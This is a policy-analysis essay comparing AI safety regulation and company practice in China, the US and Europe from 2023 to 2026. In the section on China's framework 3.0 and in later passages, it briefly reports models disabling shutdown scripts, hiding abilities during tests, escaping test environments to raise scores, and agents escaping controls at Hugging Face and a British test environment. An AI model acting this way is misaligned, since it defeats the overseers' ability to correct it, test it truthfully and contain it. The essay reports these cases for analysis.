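Even a reliable test measures only the model, whose behavior depends on more than its developer's attitude to safety. Scarce computing power can make a developer look careful, because a company with fewer chips may have a less dangerous model without having taken any precautions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible goals in a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, compared with 57% for Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag that could easily affect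 such a comparison.

Open weights have the opposite effect on tests of safeguards, because a tester who downloads a model sees only the caution trained into it, not any filters the developer adds to its own service.

Models also learn from one another's outputs. DeepSeek's models, for example, may have picked up some refusals from the OpenAI answers in their training data. Two models could therefore behave alike even though their makers have very different priorities.

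None of these comparisons of named models includes a model from SenseTime or iFlytek, the two police suppliers, so they can't show whether police work affected how a company's models behave. The nearest substitute is MiniMax, whose founder came from SenseTime, and its model placed in the middle of the Boiling the Frog results. Testing SenseTime's and iFlytek's models alongside DeepSeek's, with and without each company's filters, would be fairly cheap.

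## What happened when conditions changed, 2023 to 2026

While a company's customers and regulators keep asking for the same thing, nobody can tell whether it is acting out of habit or meeting their demands. Periods when those demands change provide better evidence. Between 2023 and 2026, chatbots became mass products, governments began to see AI as a source of national power, and armed forces wanted the best commercial models. If early uses had strongly shaped companies' practices, some of those practices should have outlasted the reasons for them. Changes within months of a new demand would instead point to competition or current regulation as the cause.

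Too much changed at once for a before-and-after comparison to isolate a cause. Cases where an organisation kept one commitment and dropped another under similar pressure are more informative, because the pressure alone can't explain both decisions. It also matters whether a new policy changed what anyone did, since a government or company can revise a document much faster than its routines.

### Chinese officials widen their concerns

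In an interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Matt Sheehan describes Chinese AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 as a way of managing public opinion, a task the leadership could leave to the Cyberspace Administration (CAC). Before ChatGPT, only the science ministry had mentioned humans losing control of AI. During 2023, several of China's best-known computer scientists said publicly that they shared foreign colleagues' fears of a catastrophe. The Party's top bodies also became more directly involved, because they had come to see AI as a matter of national power.

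In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan says this was the first time such a high-level document had used the term to mean public safety rather than content safety. The decision and some of the official explanations that followed grouped AI with large industrial accidents. Industrial safety is a separate precedent from police cameras and news feeds, and it is closer to the thinking behind European product law. Officials facing a new danger evidently have several older models to choose from.

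The regulator's daily work had changed much less. Sheehan had expected the CAC to leave companies alone after it softened the generative AI rules, but entrepreneurs he met in Shanghai that summer gave him the impression that the agency was still constantly testing their models and revising its idea of unacceptable content daily or weekly.

China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an international summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions centred at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. CnAISDA mainly represents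 China abroad and does not test models itself, although members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory do.

CnAISDA grew out of the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Their cause became more respectable in China when prominent Chinese figures attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and signed international statements. This largely fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how professions spread their ideas, and early customers played no visible part. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association largely because it wanted a voice in international discussions. By June 2025 the association gave China a representative in those discussions but had not brought about any rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

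### Three frameworks in two years

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC's guidance and has published a new AI safety framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), appeared on 9 September. The third followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency. The frameworks are not binding, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the latest one a benchmark that regulators may follow.

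| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future in which AI seeks power and competes with humans | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; prevention becomes a principle | Also covers reported cases of models deceiving testers or resisting shutdown |
| Weapons misuse | Brief | Fuller, including advice to exclude dangerous training data | Recognises risks where AI meets biology |
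| Agents | Not a main category | Not a main category | A category of their own and a long appendix |
| Risk grading | No grading system | By intelligence, type of use and scale | The same three factors, with more stress on matching measures to risk |

Chinese drafters' warnings about losing control of AI have become less hypothetical. In 2024 they said they could not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions models that had reportedly disabled the script meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities once they noticed a test, or broken out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles the intrusion at Hugging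 Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their controls, so the drafters seem to have been reacting partly to events at American laboratories.

The second version went furthest on weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the warning that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters recommended keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training and installing circuit breakers that could stop an AI system in an extreme situation. Less than two months later, the same committee's national standard for generative AI took effect. Companies prepared their filings under this standard, whose 31 risks include neither weapons nor loss of control.

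Agents receive most of the new attention in 3.0. The drafters list ways in which an agent could misuse its permissions, misunderstand a goal, rely on a corrupted tool or act on false information stored in its memory. In the Chinese text, the appendix on managing agents runs to nine pages, compared with three for the principles of risk grading. The CAC and two economic ministries had already issued a policy document on agents in May 2026, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first to treat them as more than another application of language models. The ministries and the CAC asked developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision. The guidance on agents responds to a new product and does not depend on what the police or news readers wanted ten years earlier.

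Risk grading could eventually change which companies officials examine. The filing rules are based on a service's influence on the public, but under the framework's three factors, a very capable model with few users could receive a high grade because of its intelligence alone. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. The CAC's notice on filings up to the end of October 2026 still used the public influence test.

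Sheehan and Singer think these documents are mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 publishes each in English as well as Chinese. They point out that the committee released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations a week later, and that the first version led to a plan for domestic standards within four months. The committee publishes in the same month every year, so Xi Jinping's visit to Washington can't explain why version 3.0 came out shortly before it.

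### What officials enforce

Enforcement in China still centres on content. In early September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that officials had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that infringed the rights of minors. Regulators in Beijing told platforms to upgrade their review systems, and the main chatbot companies tightened their checks on training data and answers. Some of this work would be familiar to regulators in any country, but the announcement gives no figure for lawful material that officials removed by mistake.

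China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to the rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new requirements for particular sectors. According to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026), the CAC penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. ByteDance had previously got into trouble in 2018 over its news feed and joke app.

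Officials' treatment of the first framework's recommendations shows the order of their priorities quite well. Rules on labelling were in force by September 2025, a year after the framework appeared. The same officials left its recommendations on loss of control as advice, and the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to June 2026, found no binding Chinese rule that explicitly addressed frontier risks. This is probably partly because an inspector can see whether a video has a label, while nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will escape control. Labelling also took less new work because the CAC's 2022 rules already required labels on realistic synthetic media.

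Chinese officials acknowledge some of the gap between the frameworks and practice. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre says China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Another expert says the intended system combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and official spot checks.

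Some institutions have also decided that the larger dangers are less urgent. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. An unlikely risk can still deserve high priority if the harm would be large enough, so the think tank must either think the chance is extremely small or give less weight to missing a real danger than many AI safety researchers do.

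*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) argues that companies find it hard to prioritise a distant catastrophe because a content violation is a more immediate threat that can endanger their business. SCSP, an American think tank focused on competition with China, also finds that China's frontier-risk specialists have far less authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies. When China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out six kinds of AI risk in September 2026, he began with political security and the danger that a fake video of a leader could cause unrest.

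Companies may nevertheless be changing their practices without publicizing it. SCSP cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi, Moonshot's model family, had new limits on offensive hacking. Kimi K3 had got past the controls of a British government test environment in August, and that embarrassment could explain the limits at least as well as a government framework could.

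The focus on content has therefore lasted, but the Party never stopped demanding content control, so this does not show that a habit outlasted its cause. The division of responsibility is a clearer sign of lasting influence. The CAC gained its authority over AI by regulating what people saw online, and it now guides the committee that writes about models resisting shutdown. If another agency had taken the lead on AI in 2017, the frameworks might have covered similar dangers but led to different inspections.

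### American companies return to military work

American AI companies quickly loosened their limits on military work once governments became keener customers, although Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had suggested they might keep their distance from war. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, although its usual terms barred military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, less than seven years after publishing it. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

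Google's case is good evidence of a fading influence, because the principles it adopted after the employees' protest lasted several years, until its leaders wanted defence work again. OpenAI changed its public policy about 11 months before its partnership with Anduril was announced. New demand from the government, rivalry with China and the cost of building models are enough to explain why OpenAI and Meta took on military customers. Neither company was reviving an early weapons business, though the Pentagon had paid for AI research for decades.

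Anthropic was already supplying the military when it came into conflict with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to give up two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

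In response to the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar protections.

In this dispute, Anthropic rejected its customer's terms, partly because it thought the error rate would be too high. It kept its limits even when it could lose contracts by doing so, which shows that they affected its decisions. The limits most likely came from its founders' beliefs. The dispute supports the idea that an early influence can last, but not the idea that this influence came from customers.

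### The school in Minab

Error in military AI became a much more concrete concern when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Maven system, now supplied by Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

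The cause of the strike on the school is disputed. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, but it isn't known whether Claude helped choose this target. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

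A human decision may be a weak safeguard when there are so many targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 100 teams had split the work equally, without a break, each could have spent almost two and a half hours on a target, but ten teams would have had less than 15 minutes. Even a process that chose correctly 99.9% of the time would have picked one wrong target that day. The number of people checking, and whether they had current information, could matter as much as the software's accuracy.

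Responsibility is also hard to assign when each participant can blame another. The officer may have relied on the system, Palantir on the military's data, and the model's developer on the officer's judgement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not settle this, because software that only helps a person choose targets can fall outside it. A developer also can't correct its model if it does not know whether the model contributed to a mistake. Suppliers of Chinese police cameras had a similar problem if nobody told them about wrongful stops.

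Until the Pentagon publishes its findings on the Minab strike, it will be unclear whether American forces had relaxed their standards or followed them and still killed the children. The Pentagon had made cuts to its independent testing office the year before, which raises concern about its practices, but nobody has shown that the cuts contributed to this strike.

### Weaker pledges to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its first safety framework to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI weakened its commitments in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same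 month as its dispute with the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

Within a few days, and under the same leaders, Anthropic kept a limit on its customers and weakened a limit on itself. The founders' beliefs can't fully explain both decisions. Competition seems to have determined which commitments they could keep. By refusing some military uses, the company risked losing contracts and official goodwill, but it could still build better models. A pause would have let its rivals overtake it, and its founders believed that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier.

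The concern behind the old pledges remained. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and other American AI leaders renewed their own calls to slow frontier development, as SCSP reports. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A company that says it would slow down if everyone else did may be sincere, but its safety framework then depends on a condition it doesn't control.

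It is less clear that daily practice deteriorated. OpenAI still treated Astra as potentially critical before it had proof, and the companies continued to publish test results. No leading developer is known to have carried out a long pause under the old rules, so the revisions removed a promise that nobody had fully tested. Still, a founding commitment disappeared from a policy in under three years, which is faster than one would expect from imprinting.

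### A model suspended after release

In June 2026 the Commerce Department suspended a model that had already been released. Until then, American companies had generally approved their own releases, and the department's testing centre, CAISI, had relied largely on cooperation with developers. The suspension was closer to a product recall than to the older American practices of defence contests and live experiments.

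The department acted even though Congress had not passed a general law requiring federal approval for frontier models. The obvious explanation is current concern about what such models can do. A single suspension can't establish a norm. Developers will have a standard they can prepare for if the department acts again under similar conditions and explains what evidence it needs, but they will mostly learn to avoid political attention if it acts only in cases that attract it.

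### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the deadline for the sensitive uses listed in the Act to December 2027 and the deadline for AI in products that already need a safety assessment to August 2028, as Mills reports. Companies gained 16 months in the first case and a year in the second. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, were not delayed.

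The postponement came partly from the inherited product-safety system, which relies on technical standards for the details. The standards for high-risk AI were not ready. Governments were also worried that European companies were falling behind, and businesses had lobbied hard for more time. These concerns about competition help explain why politicians responded to the missing standards with a delay.

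Europe relaxed its timetable but kept the system's main features and both of its older approaches to error. High-risk products will still need a conformity assessment and a CE mark unless legislators change the law again. Transparency duties took effect in August 2026. The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators prohibited the apps' purpose instead of setting an error rate, much as data-protection law would.

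This is moderate evidence that the legal tradition lasts, but almost no evidence about safety culture inside companies. A company that has never had to carry out the new assessment has no established routine to observe. Researchers will be best able to study this after December 2027, when they can see whether companies do the assessment carefully or treat it as paperwork. A second postponement would suggest that the tradition influences the wording of European law more than its use.

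Mistral, meanwhile, moved towards a customer outside the Act. After starting its partnership with Helsing, it reached a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry, which the ministry announced in January 2026. European governments were rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and wanted to depend less on American suppliers, and these current conditions readily explain the business. If Mistral adopts new testing habits from this work, they will come from the French military's requirements. Researchers could check whether the company later applies them to the models it sells to banks and carmakers.
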